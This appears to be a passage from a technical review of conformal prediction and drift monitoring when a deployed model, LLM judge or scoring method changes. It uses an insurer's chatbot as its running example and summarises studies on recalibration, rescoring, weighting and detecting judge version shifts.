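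Recalibrating restores the miss rate but does not restore the earlier decisions about which labels to include in each prediction set. *Coverage Hides Churn* reports eleven tests in which the list of labels grew and the method was then recalibrated. Across these tests, the decision about at least one old label changed for 53 to 90% of new images. In one example, the prediction set for a photograph of food contained two old labels, including the correct one. After 51 labels were added and the method was recalibrated, the set contained neither of them.

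Fresh calibration also does not ensure that the method stays useful. Bista and colleagues had GPT-4o estimate the probability that an email was phishing, and compared single estimates with the average of three. They calibrated each version separately for a false-positive rate of at most 1%. The observed rate was about 0.5% for both, but the filter caught 28.5% of harmful emails with single estimates and 73.2% with averages. Averaging had increased the number of distinct scores from 33 to 105, which allowed more possible thresholds. An operator who switched from averages to single estimates and recalibrated would keep the false-positive guarantee but catch less than half as many harmful emails.

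### Learners that change their own scores

Some systems change their method after every case. An insurer might divide each grade by a running estimate of how much grades vary, or automatically revise the judge's prompt after each human correction. Every epoch then contains only one case, so no method stays in place long enough to calibrate.

*The Premise Is the Problem* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies such a system in time-series forecasting. A fixed model forecasts the next 96 values of a series, and a small learner corrects these forecasts and updates itself as outcomes arrive. The score is the squared forecast error divided by the learner's estimate of its uncertainty, which includes an estimate of the noise in the data. A conformal test martingale monitors the scores, and an alarm makes the learner adapt faster.

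Han and colleagues first ran this system on synthetic data whose underlying parameters never changed. Each test had 60 runs of 20,000 steps. With a 5% limit on false alarms, no more than about three runs in each test should have raised a false alarm.

| Set-up | Runs with a false alarm, out of 60 |
|---|---|
| The learner updates its noise estimate | 60 |
| The noise estimate stays fixed | 1 to 3 |
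| The learner updates an estimate that starts at the true value | 2 |
| The learner updates for 2,000 or 5,000 steps before monitoring begins | 0 |
| Randomly reordered data, all learning on | 60 |
| Randomly reordered data, no learning of the noise estimate or related settings | 1 |

The reordered data are exchangeable by construction, so the learner must be making the scores non-exchangeable. Its noise estimate starts too high and gradually falls towards the true value. Because the scores are divided by this estimate, their average climbs from 90.2 to 96.1, and each new score tends to exceed most of the earlier ones. The martingale therefore responds as it would to a steady deterioration.

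A fixed estimate did not cause false alarms, even though it was about three times too large, because it made every score too small by a similar factor and left the ranks unchanged. Gradually correcting such an error can cause false alarms. A longer warm-up removed them in this simulation, but a standard test still found dependence between successive scores in 17 of the 60 runs with the 2,000-step warm-up. The absence of alarms therefore did not show that the scores were exchangeable.

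Scores can also lose exchangeability when the method stays fixed but successive scores share data. When a new 96-step forecast starts at every step, successive forecasts share 95 of 96 outcomes. Han and colleagues isolated this effect by keeping the scorer fixed at the true parameters. The alarm level was crossed in 58 or 59 of 60 runs with shared outcomes, compared with 2 or 3 when every forecast had fresh outcomes. An insurer would create the same problem by scoring each day with the average grade of the last 30 days. Using only non-overlapping periods restores the guarantee for a fixed scorer, but not for one that is still learning.

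The tests on real data are harder to interpret. Han and colleagues used five public series of weather, traffic and electricity measurements with three forecasting models. The standard martingale crossed its alarm level in all 180 runs, where exchangeable scores would have produced at most about nine crossings. However, it also crossed that level in all 45 runs on the forecasting models' errors without any learner. Real measurements are dependent over time, so these results do not show that self-updating caused the alarms, and the evidence for that effect comes from the synthetic tests.

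A learner can also hide a real change. When Han and colleagues introduced a lasting shift, the learner adjusted within 96 steps and its errors soon looked normal again. The uncorrected model's scores stayed at 14 to 17 times their earlier level for at least 2,000 steps. An alarm on the uncorrected model's errors detected the shift within 960 steps in 28 of 45 test runs, while the same alarm on the learner's errors detected it in none. An operator of a self-updating system can therefore run a frozen copy and monitor its scores. The frozen copy's method doesn't change, but the data are still dependent, so Han and colleagues do not claim a guaranteed false-alarm rate for this alarm.

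## Reusing evidence from the old method: rescoring, weighting and transfer

Recalibrating from scratch after each method change can take the insurer weeks of reviews. The insurer can avoid some of this work if it kept enough evidence from the old method.

| Stored from the old method | What the operator can do | What it has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Cases with correct answers | Score them again with the new method | Old and new cases are exchangeable |
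| Labelled cases in an outdated format | Convert them, with the help of unlabelled pairs in both formats | The model's uncertainty reveals how far converted cases differ from real ones |
| Scores and the features of each case | Reweight them for a changed mix of cases | Each kind of case still gets the same range of scores |
| Separate scores for several methods | Use the largest threshold | The method in use is one of these |
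| Scores only | Keep them at a reduced weight | Old and new scores have similar distributions |
| Averages only | Nothing that carries a guarantee | |

### Rescoring stored cases

*Rescoring* applies the new method to stored earlier cases. The calibration scores s(Zᵢ, m) become s(Zᵢ, m′), so the same function scores every case, and exchangeable cases again give exchangeable scores. An insurer with 1,000 stored questions and correct answers has a full calibration set on the day of the change, without any new labels.

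How much the operator has to rerun depends on what changed. If only the judge or the scoring rule is new, the operator can rescore the stored replies. If the model version, the prompt or the quantization is new, the operator has to run the model on the old questions again and score the new answers.

When the temperature changes, the operator can sometimes compute the new scores without rerunning the model. If the model chooses among listed answers that are each one token long (a token is a word fragment, the unit in which a model produces text), the operator can take the probabilities stored at temperature 1, raise each to the power 1/T, where T is the new temperature, and rescale them to add up to 1. This fails for longer answers because Doula and Mühlhäuser apply the temperature to the probabilities of the model's whole vocabulary at every token, and the operator would need all of those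 rather than one probability per answer. If the model writes free text, a new temperature produces different replies, so the operator has to run the model again.

The labels must also still be valid. The correct answer to a question can be reused until the insurer rewrites the policy, but a reviewer's verdict that the old model's reply was wrong does not apply to the new model's reply. Long conversations are also hard to reuse, because customers wrote their later messages in response to the old model.

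Finally, the new method must not have been chosen or tuned on the stored cases. This requirement is easy to violate because a log of old questions is a convenient place to try out a new prompt. Suppose an engineer tests 20 equally good prompts on 100 stored cases and keeps the one with the lowest threshold because it gives the smallest prediction sets. If the prompts' scores vary independently, the true miss rate at that threshold averages about 16% instead of 10%. The bias would usually be smaller because similar prompts have correlated scores, and calibrating on separate cases removes it. A provider causes the same problem if it trains its next model on the insurer's logs, possibly without the insurer ever finding out.

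METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, used a similar approach when it moved to a new set of tasks in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). It remeasured earlier models on the new tasks instead of joining the old results to the new ones. METR's series tracks the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. The series is not conformal and has no coverage guarantee, but it had the same comparability problem. Rerunning works only while the old models are still available.

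Rescoring corrects for a change of method, but not for a change in customers. If January's questions no longer resemble June's, the insurer needs newer cases. *Assessing the Calibration in Toxicological In Vitro Models with Conformal Prediction* (Morger, Svensson and colleagues, 2021) gives an early example from Tox21, a public collection of laboratory toxicity tests released in three batches. Models calibrated on the first batch made more errors on the last batch than the guarantee allows. Calibrating on the middle batch instead reduced the excess errors without retraining the models.

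### Converting labelled cases to a new format

Sometimes the new model cannot take the stored cases as input. Suppose the insurer's labelled cases are phone transcripts, and its new model accepts only web forms. For a few weeks, clerks also enter some calls into the form. This produces unlabelled pairs, each containing a transcript and a form for the same enquiry.

Doula (2026), in *Conformal Calibration Transfer*, uses such pairs as follows.

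1. Train a converter on the pairs to turn a transcript into the matching form.
2. Convert the labelled transcripts and score them with the new model.
3. Compare the model's uncertainty (one minus its highest probability) on converted forms and on real ones. Find the level at which the share of converted forms below it exceeds the share of real forms by the most. A large gap indicates that real forms are harder.
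4. Add a margin for sampling error to the gap and subtract the total from α before computing the threshold.

If the target is 10% and the total is 0.03, the operator calibrates for a 7% miss rate. But the margin alone can use up the allowance. At 95% confidence, Doula's formula gives a margin of 0.094 with 1,000 unlabelled examples of each kind and 0.030 with 10,000.

Some assumption is necessary at this point. Doula proves that if a method has no labels in the new format and must be valid for every possible relation between forms and answers, its sets will in the worst case contain on average at least 90% of all labels when the target coverage is 90%. The assumption here is that the gap in the true scores exceeds the gap in the model's uncertainty by at most a small amount ε. If the total in step 4 is also at most α, coverage is at least 1 − α − ε with high probability over the unlabelled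 samples. A model that is confidently wrong on web forms would violate this assumption, because its errors would not show up as uncertainty.

Doula tested the method only on images. In two tests, the model classified corrupted versions of labelled clean images. Another test used labelled radar images in place of optical satellite images of the same places.

| Test | New labels available | Conversion only | Conversion and uncertainty correction |
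|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100-C (100 labels) | 0.89 (37.6) | 0.89 (37.2) | 0.92 (44.4) |
| Tiny-ImageNet-C (200 labels) | 0.90 (69.7) | 0.90 (70.2) | 0.93 (86.3) |
| Radar to optical | 0.89 (1.02) | 0.90 (1.04) | 0.99 (2.51) |

*Coverage, with average set size in brackets, for a target of 0.90, from Doula.*

Conversion alone did about as well as fresh labels in these averages, and the correction mostly made the sets larger. But in 11 of the 328 combinations of data and converter, conversion alone fell short of the target coverage by more than one percentage point, with average coverage of 87.9%. The correction restored coverage in all 11, but it overshot to an average of 97.8%, with sets 1.82 times as large.

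In the radar test, the measured gap was 0.32, far above the allowance of 0.10. The theorem therefore guarantees coverage of only about 68%, less ε, although observed coverage was 99%. An operator in that position would do better to collect some labels. If clerks can re-enter the labelled calls, the insurer can rescore them directly and doesn't need a converter.

### Reweighting for a changed mix of cases

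If the method is the same but the mix of cases has changed, old scores remain useful when weighted correctly. In *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues weight each calibration case by its *likelihood ratio*, which is how common that kind of case is now divided by how common it was during calibration.

When the storm raises disputed claims from 20% to 60% of the insurer's questions, each disputed claim gets a weight of 0.6/0.2 = 3, and each billing question gets 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. With 80 billing questions and 20 disputed claims in the calibration set, the weights add up to 40 + 60 = 100. The new threshold is the smallest score for which cases scoring at or below it carry at least 90% of the total weight, which includes the new case's own weight.

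Nine of the 100 calibration scores lie above the old threshold of 0.82. If three of them come from billing questions and six from disputed claims, the nine together now have 19.5% of the calibration weight, so the threshold has to rise. The reweighting also makes the threshold less stable. The effective number of cases, commonly measured as the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares, falls from 100 to 50.

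The weights work because they replace the proof's assumption that every case is equally likely to be the new one. If we know which n+1 cases occurred but not their order, the probability that a given case is the new one is proportional to its likelihood ratio.

When cases fall into a few named groups, setting a separate threshold for each group achieves the same thing as weighting, without any ratios. Weights are more useful when cases vary continuously. The operator can then estimate the ratios by training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. If the classifier gives an input probability r of being new, the input's ratio is proportional to r/(1−r). The new cases don't need labels, but the old and new inputs must overlap, because weighting can't make up for a kind of question that is missing from the old data.

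Likelihood-ratio weighting does not correct for a changed method. In the earlier example, where the new method returns √s instead of s, the customers are the same, so every ratio is 1, the threshold stays at 0.9 and the miss rate is still 19%. Recording the method as a feature of each case does not help, because no current case uses the old method. Every old case then has a likelihood ratio of zero, and the calibration set is empty again.

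### Weighted martingales

The same weights can be used to compute a conformal p-value, which can then trigger an alarm. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) adds up the normalised weights of the cases that score higher than the new one, instead of counting those cases. Suppose a disputed claim arrives after the storm with a score just above 0.82. Its ordinary p-value is between 9/101 and 10/101, or about 0.09 to 0.10. Weighting raises this to between 19.5/103 and 22.5/103, or about 0.19 to 0.22, because such scores are now more common.

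A martingale that bets on weighted p-values tests a narrower hypothesis than exchangeability. Under this hypothesis, the relation between inputs and outcomes is unchanged, and the estimated ratios correctly describe the change in inputs. An alarm is evidence that at least one of these assumptions is false.

WATCH runs a separate martingale on the inputs alone, using their distance to the nearest known case. When this martingale detects a change, the main martingale begins to estimate weights. If both then raise an alarm, Prinster and colleagues attribute it to inputs too unfamiliar to correct for. If only the main martingale does, they attribute it to a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes.

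In a test on US medical spending data, the inputs changed after 500 of 3,000 cases in a way that made prediction easier. An ordinary martingale raised an alarm anyway, while the weighted one did not, and the weighted prediction intervals became narrower without losing coverage. In a test with artificially brightened photographs, the weighted martingale raised no alarm under mild or moderate brightening but did at the strongest level, when 70% of the images were altered.

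The weights did not speed up the detection of harmful changes.

| Data | Weighted martingale | Ordinary martingale | Sequential test on misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 115 | 475 |
| Bicycle hire | 190 | 192 | 608 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 170 | 813 |

*Mean delay in cases after the relation between inputs and outcomes changed, with a 1% limit on false alarms, from Prinster and colleagues.*

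The large gap is between betting on ranks and tracking misses. A miss carries less information per case than a rank because it records only whether a score exceeded the threshold.

The p-values are independent if, given the values seen so far, the next case does not depend on their order. The first four versions of the paper left out this condition, but the current version includes it, and it holds for the hypothesis above. However, the software freezes the reference set once it starts to estimate weights. This shortcut makes the p-values dependent again, so the exact false-alarm limit does not apply to it.

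If an insurer replaces its judge, WATCH would behave reasonably but give a misleading diagnosis. Because the questions stay the same, the main martingale would grow but the input martingale would not. Prinster and colleagues' rule would then indicate that the relation between inputs and outcomes had changed, when only the grading had changed.

### Scores from several known methods

Some providers switch between a few settings without notice, for example to a lower-precision version of the model at busy times. An operator that has calibrated each setting separately can use the largest threshold. Raising a threshold only adds answers to a prediction set, so coverage is at least 90% in every calibrated setting. Doula and Mühlhäuser prove this under the usual condition that calibration and new cases are exchangeable within each setting.

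Using the largest threshold for every setting can make the prediction sets larger than necessary, depending on which setting is running. Suppose three settings need thresholds of 0.70, 0.82 and 0.95. With a threshold of 0.95, a set includes every answer with a probability of at least 0.05. If four answers have probabilities of 0.55, 0.30, 0.10 and 0.05, the set contains all four, while the second setting's own threshold of 0.82 would give two. If the third setting is running, the sets are no larger than necessary, because 0.95 is the threshold it needs.

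The published set sizes for CommonsenseQA, which has five options per question, show the favourable case. At a deployed temperature of 0.5, the average set for Qwen2.5-7B contained 1.37 answers with matched calibration and 1.35 with the largest threshold. The figures are probably this close because low temperatures already required the highest threshold on this task.

Doula and Mühlhäuser also tried using the model's probabilities to identify plausible settings, then taking the largest threshold among only those. This can leave fewer thresholds to compare, but the method has to split its allowed 10% error between identifying the setting and covering the answer. The average set grew to 2.01 answers for Qwen2.5-7B and to 4.96 out of five for Qwen2.5-3B.

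Another option is *pooled* calibration, which puts the scores from all settings into one calibration set. Coverage is correct on average if settings occur in use in the same proportions as in the pool, but it can still be wrong for each setting. For example, if half the scores are uniform between 0 and 1 and half are the square roots of such scores, the pooled threshold for 90% coverage is 0.932. The miss rate is 6.8% for the first half and 13.2% for the second. In Doula and Mühlhäuser's main test on MMLU-Pro, which used a single setting throughout, pooled calibration covered only 68.6% of cases.

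Neither approach covers a method not on the list. The largest threshold from five past model versions gives no guarantee for the sixth. Once the operator has calibrated the sixth version and knows it is running, the operator can use that version's own threshold.

### Old scores alone

Suppose the insurer deleted its customers' questions for privacy reasons and kept only the scores. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, give a limit on how much coverage such scores can cost. The operator gives calibration score i a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, fixed in advance, and gives the new score a weight of 1. Dividing each weight by the sum of all of them gives normalised weights w̃ᵢ. With a threshold based on these weights,

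coverage ≥ 1 − α − Σ w̃ᵢdᵢ

where dᵢ is the total variation distance between the sequence of scores and the same sequence with score i and the new score swapped. If the scores are exchangeable, swapping two of them changes nothing, every dᵢ is zero and the usual guarantee returns.

The proof is short when all the weights are equal. A score is *high* if it lies above the (1−α)-quantile of all n+1 scores, so at most a share α of them are high. The new score is a miss exactly when it is high. Swapping it with score i moves it to position i without changing which scores are high, so the miss rate equals the probability that position i holds a high score in the swapped sequence. This probability differs from the one for the original sequence by at most dᵢ. The original probabilities average at most α over the n+1 positions, so the miss rate is at most α plus the average of the dᵢ over those positions,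 with dₙ₊₁ = 0.

Now suppose the insurer has 1,000 scores from the old method and 50 from the new one, all with a weight of 1. The old scores have 1,000/1,051 of the total weight. If the new method's scores never overlap with the old ones, each old dᵢ can be 1, which lowers the coverage bound by 0.95. The insurer wanted to guarantee 0.90, so the bound falls below zero and is useless. If each old dᵢ is 0.05, the bound falls by 0.048 and coverage is at least 85.2%.

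These distances are between whole sequences, and a swap disturbs two positions. For independent scores, if one old score and one new score have distributions a distance d apart, the swapped sequences can be up to 2d − d² apart. A distance of 0.05 between single scores therefore gives a dᵢ of up to 0.0975 and a cost of up to 0.093. (If every calibration score is old and all scores are independent, the simpler limit on the loss, 0.05, still applies and is tighter.)

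The insurer's 50 new scores give a valid threshold by themselves, although the true miss rate has a standard deviation of about 4.1 percentage points. Adding 1,000 scores with the same distribution would reduce the standard deviation to 0.9 points. That reduction would justify losing one or two points of guaranteed coverage, but it would hardly justify losing nine.

The insurer also cannot confirm from 50 new scores that the total variation distance is small. The largest gap between the two cumulative distributions never exceeds that distance, and even this gap is uncertain by about 0.19 at 95% confidence with 50 scores. If the insurer had enough new scores to establish that the old ones are safe to use, it would have little need for the old ones.

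Old scores matter more when there are very few new ones. At α = 0.10, the threshold is finite only if the calibration weights add up to at least 9. With five new scores, the old ones must supply a weight of 4, which is 40% of the total weight including the new case. In the worst case, this lowers the coverage guarantee from 90% to 50%. From the ninth new score on, the operator can set the old weights to zero and still have a finite threshold.

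If the operator does not know when changes happen, it can reduce the weight of each score steadily with age, for example by 1% per case. Barber and colleagues show that a change k cases ago then lowers coverage by at most 0.99ᵏ. This limit is 0.61 after 50 cases, 0.37 after 100 and 0.10 after 229, so the guarantee is weak soon after a change. The weights also decay when nothing has changed, which limits the effective calibration set to about 200 cases however long the series is.

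In a simulation with 2,000 cases and two abrupt changes, Barber and colleagues compared equal and decaying weights for a regression model that they refitted after every case. Average coverage was 83.5% with equal weights and 88.4% with decaying weights, which made the intervals 14% wider. When they also gave recent cases more weight in fitting the model, coverage rose to 90.6% and the intervals were narrower than with equal weights. These averages include the long stretches between changes, and coverage with equal weights fell steeply just after each change.

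For a planned method change, the insurer does not need gradual decay, because it can set the weights in advance to drop to zero on the day of the change. If it chooses the weights after inspecting the scores, the bound in this form no longer applies.

### Why matching averages fails

The old threshold can't be kept just by shifting the new scores to have the same mean as the old ones, which is a common shortcut. The threshold depends on the highest tenth of the scores, which the mean does not determine. Suppose the old scores are uniform between 0 and 1, and the new scores, once shifted, are uniform between −0.25 and 1.25. Both have a mean of 0.5, but the old threshold of 0.9 gives a miss rate of 10% under the old method and (1.25 − 0.9)/1.5, or 23%, under the new one.

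Matching the standard deviation as well would fix this example but not the general problem. Suppose a third of the new scores are 0.908 and the rest are 0.296. The new scores then have the same mean (0.5) and standard deviation (0.289) as the old ones, but a third of them are misses.

Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, describes the same difficulty for AI evaluation in general. Different sets of results can have the same average, so a report of the average may lack the detail that a later conclusion depends on. This is a reason for the insurer to keep individual scores, and preferably the cases behind them, instead of monthly means.

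Even when matching appears to work, it can also hide the deterioration that the insurer wanted to detect. If the new model's grades are lower because its replies really are worse, shifting them back to the old mean removes that difference.

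## Telling a changed judge from a changed model

Falling grades alone cannot show whether the model or the judge has changed, so the insurer can add an *anchor set* of fixed cases with frozen human labels. The current judge scores these cases repeatedly, and if their grades change, the judge has changed.

When a newer version of the judge gives a model lower scores, an insurer can't assume that the judge is right and the model has become worse. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared four successive releases of the MiniMax models as judges on three sets of paired replies. No release was significantly more accurate than the one before, and the latest still changed 14.7% of its verdicts on one set when the two replies swapped places.

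### Betting on the gap between judge and human

Li starts from k stored replies with human labels and keeps them out of all other calibration. At every ρ-th position of the stream, the current judge scores one anchor drawn at random. Grades run from 0 to 1, and a higher grade means a better reply, the reverse of a nonconformity score. For an anchor with human label h and judge's grade y, the statistic is

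g = (y − h + 1) / 2

The value of g lies between 0 and 1 and equals 0.5 when the judge and the human agree. The baseline q is the average of g over the whole anchor set under the launch judge. A judge that was stricter than people from the start causes no alarm as long as it stays equally strict.

Each reading then multiplies a wealth that started at 1:

1 + λ(q − g) for a harsher judge, and 1 + λ(g − q) for a more lenient one.

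The stake λ depends only on earlier readings and has a cap that keeps the factor from going negative. If the judge has not changed, the expected value of g is q and the expected factor is 1, so Ville's inequality applies. Li runs both bets for each of R grading criteria and raises an alarm when either bet's wealth on any criterion reaches 2R/α. With five criteria and a 10% limit on false alarms (α = 0.1), that level is 100.

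Suppose the launch judge agreed with the human labels on average, so q = 0.5 and the largest stake is 2. A new judge grades half of the anchors 0.3 below their labels and half 0.1 above. At the largest stake, these readings multiply wealth by 1.3 and 0.9 respectively. Wealth therefore grows by 17% for each pair of readings, one of each kind, and reaches 100 after about 59 readings. That takes about 300 positions if every fifth position has an anchor, and about 1,200 if every twentieth does.

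This process is anytime-valid, but it isn't conformal, because it compares the mean of a bounded quantity with a known baseline and uses no ranks. It doesn't use the customers' cases, so they need not be exchangeable.

The baseline is exact only if an unchanged judge would reproduce its launch grades. Li calls it exact because those grades are on file, but many judges grade the same reply differently from one call to the next. If repeated grades of one reply have a standard deviation of 0.1, a baseline computed from one grade for each of 200 anchors will typically be off by about 0.0035 on the scale of g. A bettor can exploit even this small error, and with a spread of 0.1 in g, it would raise a false alarm after roughly 7,000 readings. Scoring each anchor several times at launch delays the false alarm, and a small tolerance around the baseline can prevent it.

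### From two alarm times to a verdict

A separate monitor watches the model. A cheap judge grades every reply and the main judge grades a sample. For each combination of criterion and topic, a betting process tests whether the mean has fallen more than 0.05 below its launch level. Li combines the two alarm times with a *guard window* of W positions:

- **No change**, if neither process raises an alarm.
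- **Judge**, if the anchor alarm comes before the model alarm, at most W positions after it, or without any model alarm.
- **Model**, if the model alarm comes and no anchor alarm has come by the end of the next W positions.

Only a change in the judge can affect the results on the anchors. A new model version or a storm changes the incoming replies, but not the stored replies or their labels. So if only the model has changed, the probability of concluding that the judge has changed is at most α, however wide the window is.

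The opposite error, blaming the model for a change in the judge, has no such limit. The model monitor uses the same judge, so a harsher judge also lowers the customers' grades and can set off the model alarm. The verdict is then wrong whenever this alarm comes more than W positions before the anchor alarm. Li claims in the conclusion that the probability of this error is guaranteed to be at most α, but the propositions bound only the error in the other direction.

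In a test on one dataset, the judge's grades were artificially lowered by 0.25. With 200 anchors, one at every fifth position, and a window of 50, Li's rule correctly attributed the drop to the judge in all 60 runs. With 50 anchors, one at every twentieth position, it wrongly attributed the drop to the model in 48 of 60 runs. The median time to an anchor alarm had risen from 120 positions to 420, and the model alarm usually came much sooner.

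The insurer can score anchors more often or widen the window. The only drawback of a wider window is delay. If the judge grades 1,000 replies a week, a window of 300 adds about two days before the insurer can conclude that the model has changed.

### Results with real judge changes

Li tested the rule on two public datasets with human ratings, HelpSteer2 (assistant replies) and TL;DR (summaries). Each stream had 1,200 positions with a change at position 300, and Li ran each setting 60 times. In one test, Li switched the judge from Google's gemini-3.1-pro-preview to gemini-3.5-flash, which raised average grades by at most 0.07.

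| Anchors | HelpSteer2 | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| 50, one at every 20th position | 4 of 60 | 4 of 60 |
| 150, one at every 8th position | 37 of 60 | 23 of 60 |
| 200, one at every 5th position | 60 of 60 | 50 of 60 |

*Runs in which Li's rule detected the new judge version.*

The anchor schedule probably matters more than the size of the anchor set. With 200 anchors, detection on HelpSteer2 took a median of 498 positions, or about 100 readings, but the sparsest schedule yields only 45 readings between the change and the end of the stream. A larger set adds no readings, because anchors are drawn with replacement. The perfect score also needs a small correction, since Li's comparison with other detectors, which leaves out alarms before the change, gives 97% (58 of 60) for the same test.

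The rule never misclassified the new judge version as a change in the model, but Li points out that the setup partly guaranteed this result. The new judge was more lenient, and the model monitor detects only falling grades, so the change could not have triggered it.

A stricter prompt for the same judge gave a fairer test. It lowered most average grades by 0.04 to 0.15 on HelpSteer2 and by 0.10 to 0.23 on TL;DR, enough to set off the model alarm.

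| Guard window | HelpSteer2 | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 29 of 120 | 5 of 120 |
| 150 | 18 of 120 | 1 of 120 |
| 300 | 10 of 120 | 0 of 120 |

*Runs in which Li's rule wrongly blamed the model for the stricter prompt.*

With the widest window, the rule was right in 110 of 120 runs on HelpSteer2. In half of the 120 runs the model had also got worse, and Li counts "judge" as correct there too, on the grounds that a changed judge invalidates the model alarm. So 53 of the 110 correct verdicts left a real deterioration unreported, and an insurer that gets a "judge" verdict still has to check the model. When only the model had changed, the rule identified it in 41 of 60 runs on HelpSteer2 and 56 of 60 on TL;DR, and most of the other runs ended without an alarm.

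Li also tried a common alternative on the same anchor readings, repeating a rolling-window z-test at every reading with a 5% error rate. The test raised false alarms on 75% of unchanged HelpSteer2 streams and 67% of unchanged TL;DR streams. Page–Hinkley, a classical change detector, stayed within its 10% false-alarm limit after calibration on 60 unchanged streams, but it detected the lenient judge in only 8% of runs on HelpSteer2 and 40% on TL;DR.

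### What a mean can hide

Li's process responds only to the judge's average gap from the human labels. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) found changes that are poorly summarized by an average. Zhang and Yang had the old and new versions of three open-weight models score the same machine-learning research proposals.

After the update from Mistral-Small 3.1 to 3.2, 93% of 300 proposals were tied at one score, and 59% of the top-30% selection changed. The update caused only part of this turnover. When the old version scored the proposals a second time, 38% of its own selection changed, and in a separate comparison that allows for such noise, the update added about 14 percentage points. The ties are a more serious fault than the turnover.

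The new version still wrote specific comments on each proposal, and the number of defects it listed still distinguished flawed proposals from sound ones, but its final score no longer did. Rewording the prompt partly fixed this. The same update caused no collapse on code reviews, where the most common score accounted for only 31% of cases. An insurer would therefore have to test a new judge on insurance replies, because its results on other tasks are weak evidence of how it will score them.

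Recalibration would restore the miss rate, but the grades would still hardly tell one reply from another.

The update from Gemma 3 to Gemma 4 would be harder to notice. The new version was stricter on weak proposals by 0.80 standard deviations and more lenient on strong ones by 0.43. These differences nearly cancelled over the whole pool, where the shift was 0.11 with an interval that included zero. An anchor process that bets on the mean could run for a long time after such a change without raising an alarm.

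Zhang and Yang propose an audit of about 200 judge calls on anchors before the new judge goes into use.

1. If more than half of the scores are identical, or sound and flawed cases are barely apart, do not use the judge.
2. If the old and new rankings agree less than repeated rankings by either version do, score the cases again with the new judge or keep the old one.
3. If more than 10% of accept-or-reject decisions change but the ranking holds, recalibrate.

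Zhang and Yang set these limits by convention, after seeing part of their data. The audit complements Li's process because it checks rankings. But it is a single test before a planned replacement and has no anytime-valid guarantee.

### Why recalibration cannot restore an ordering

If a new judge grades every reply 0.1 lower, adding 0.1 restores the old scale. If it compresses the scale but ranks replies in the same order, some increasing function converts old grades into new ones. Neither correction works if the new judge grades by different criteria.

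Suppose the old judge gave accuracy a weight of 0.7 and completeness 0.3, and the new one reverses these weights.

| Reply | Accuracy | Completeness | Old grade | New grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.66 | 0.34 |

The old judge grades reply A above reply B, at 0.75 and 0.66, and the new judge reverses their order. No increasing function of the old grades could do that. In fact, no function of any kind could turn the old grades into the new ones, because B and C have the same old grade but new grades of 0.74 and 0.34.

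Zhang and Yang prove the general version for judges that add up weighted criteria and then apply an increasing function. An increasing conversion exists if the new weights are a positive multiple of the old ones. If the weights are not proportional and the cases are varied enough, the two judges order some pair differently, so no monotone conversion works. In their data, the best straight-line conversion reduced the spread of the differences between old and new scores by less than 8% for both Qwen and Gemma, even though it used every proposal in the pool.

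If the judge changes between March and June, rescoring the stored cases still gives a valid threshold, but the replies flagged in June will have failed a different standard from those flagged in March.

### Severity as one number

Educational testing has long treated strictness as a property of the rater. *Many-facet Rasch measurement*, a standard model for this, predicts how likely a rater is to award a score of c + 1 rather than c. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) applies it to human and model raters of summaries in the form

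log(P(c + 1) / P(c)) = θ − ρ − δ − τ

where θ is the quality of the summary, ρ the severity of the rater, δ the difficulty of the criterion and τ the difficulty of the step from c to c + 1. Severity is a single number that the model subtracts for every summary alike, so this form cannot describe the Gemma update, which was harsher on weak work and kinder to strong work.

Judges still differ widely in severity. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 language models grade 977 Portuguese exam essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The strictest and most lenient models differed by 219 points in their average grades, although all 12 correlated about equally well with the human grades (0.47 to 0.56). All five version changes in the study shifted severity, by up to 133 points. Calibration against human-graded essays nearly eliminated a spurious 133-point decline, but the models still disagreed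 about individual essays.

Having both versions grade the same 20 essays was enough to detect four of the five shifts, and the smallest shift would have needed about 100 essays. Comparing two grades of the same essay removes the differences between essays, so few essays are needed. For the same reason, an insurer could detect a changed judge from the old judge's stored grades alone. It would need human labels to know which version is closer to people's judgement.

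Severity can also distort scores from human reviewers. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, studied 2,611 recordings of job interviews that an AI agent conducted between March and August 2026. One reviewer scored recordings in every batch. Another joined in May and scored the same batches 0.79 standard deviations lower. The average score hardly changed over the period (0.002 standard deviations per month), but adjusting for the reviewers showed that the agent had improved by 0.53 standard deviations.

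The change in the average score equals the change in the agent's adjusted score plus, for each reviewer, the change in their share of the recordings times their severity. By 10 August the stricter reviewer scored 112 of 260 recordings, or 43%, which lowered the average by 0.43 × 0.79 = 0.34. The agent's adjusted score had risen by 0.48 since 9 May, so the raw average rose by only 0.13 (0.14 if calculated from the rounded figures).

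The adjustment is possible because the two reviewers overlapped. Zhang and Esposito argue that "a judge version is a rater", so an insurer can run the old and new judges side by side for some weeks and estimate the difference in the same way. It should estimate the difference separately for each criterion, because the gap between the reviewers varied. The stricter reviewer scored 1.40 standard deviations lower on delays in the conversation but only 0.13 lower on its structure, and flagged fewer critical failures.

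Overlap cannot reveal a drift that all raters share. If both reviewers gradually became more forgiving, the agent would appear to improve. Zhang and Esposito have to assume this did not happen.

### Old anchors and current replies

Frozen labels protect against such drift only as long as they remain correct. Suppose the insurer extends its cover to flood damage. A stored reply that denies flood cover was right when a reviewer labelled it but is now wrong. If the insurer updates the judge's instructions to match, the judge will mark the reply down and the anchor alarm may sound. The judge has changed, but the label needs correcting.

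Li recommends relabelling the anchors from time to time. Each refresh needs a new baseline, and if the judge changed unnoticed shortly before, the new baseline will include that change, so later comparisons against it won't reveal the change. Scoring the old and new anchors side by side for a while reduces this risk.

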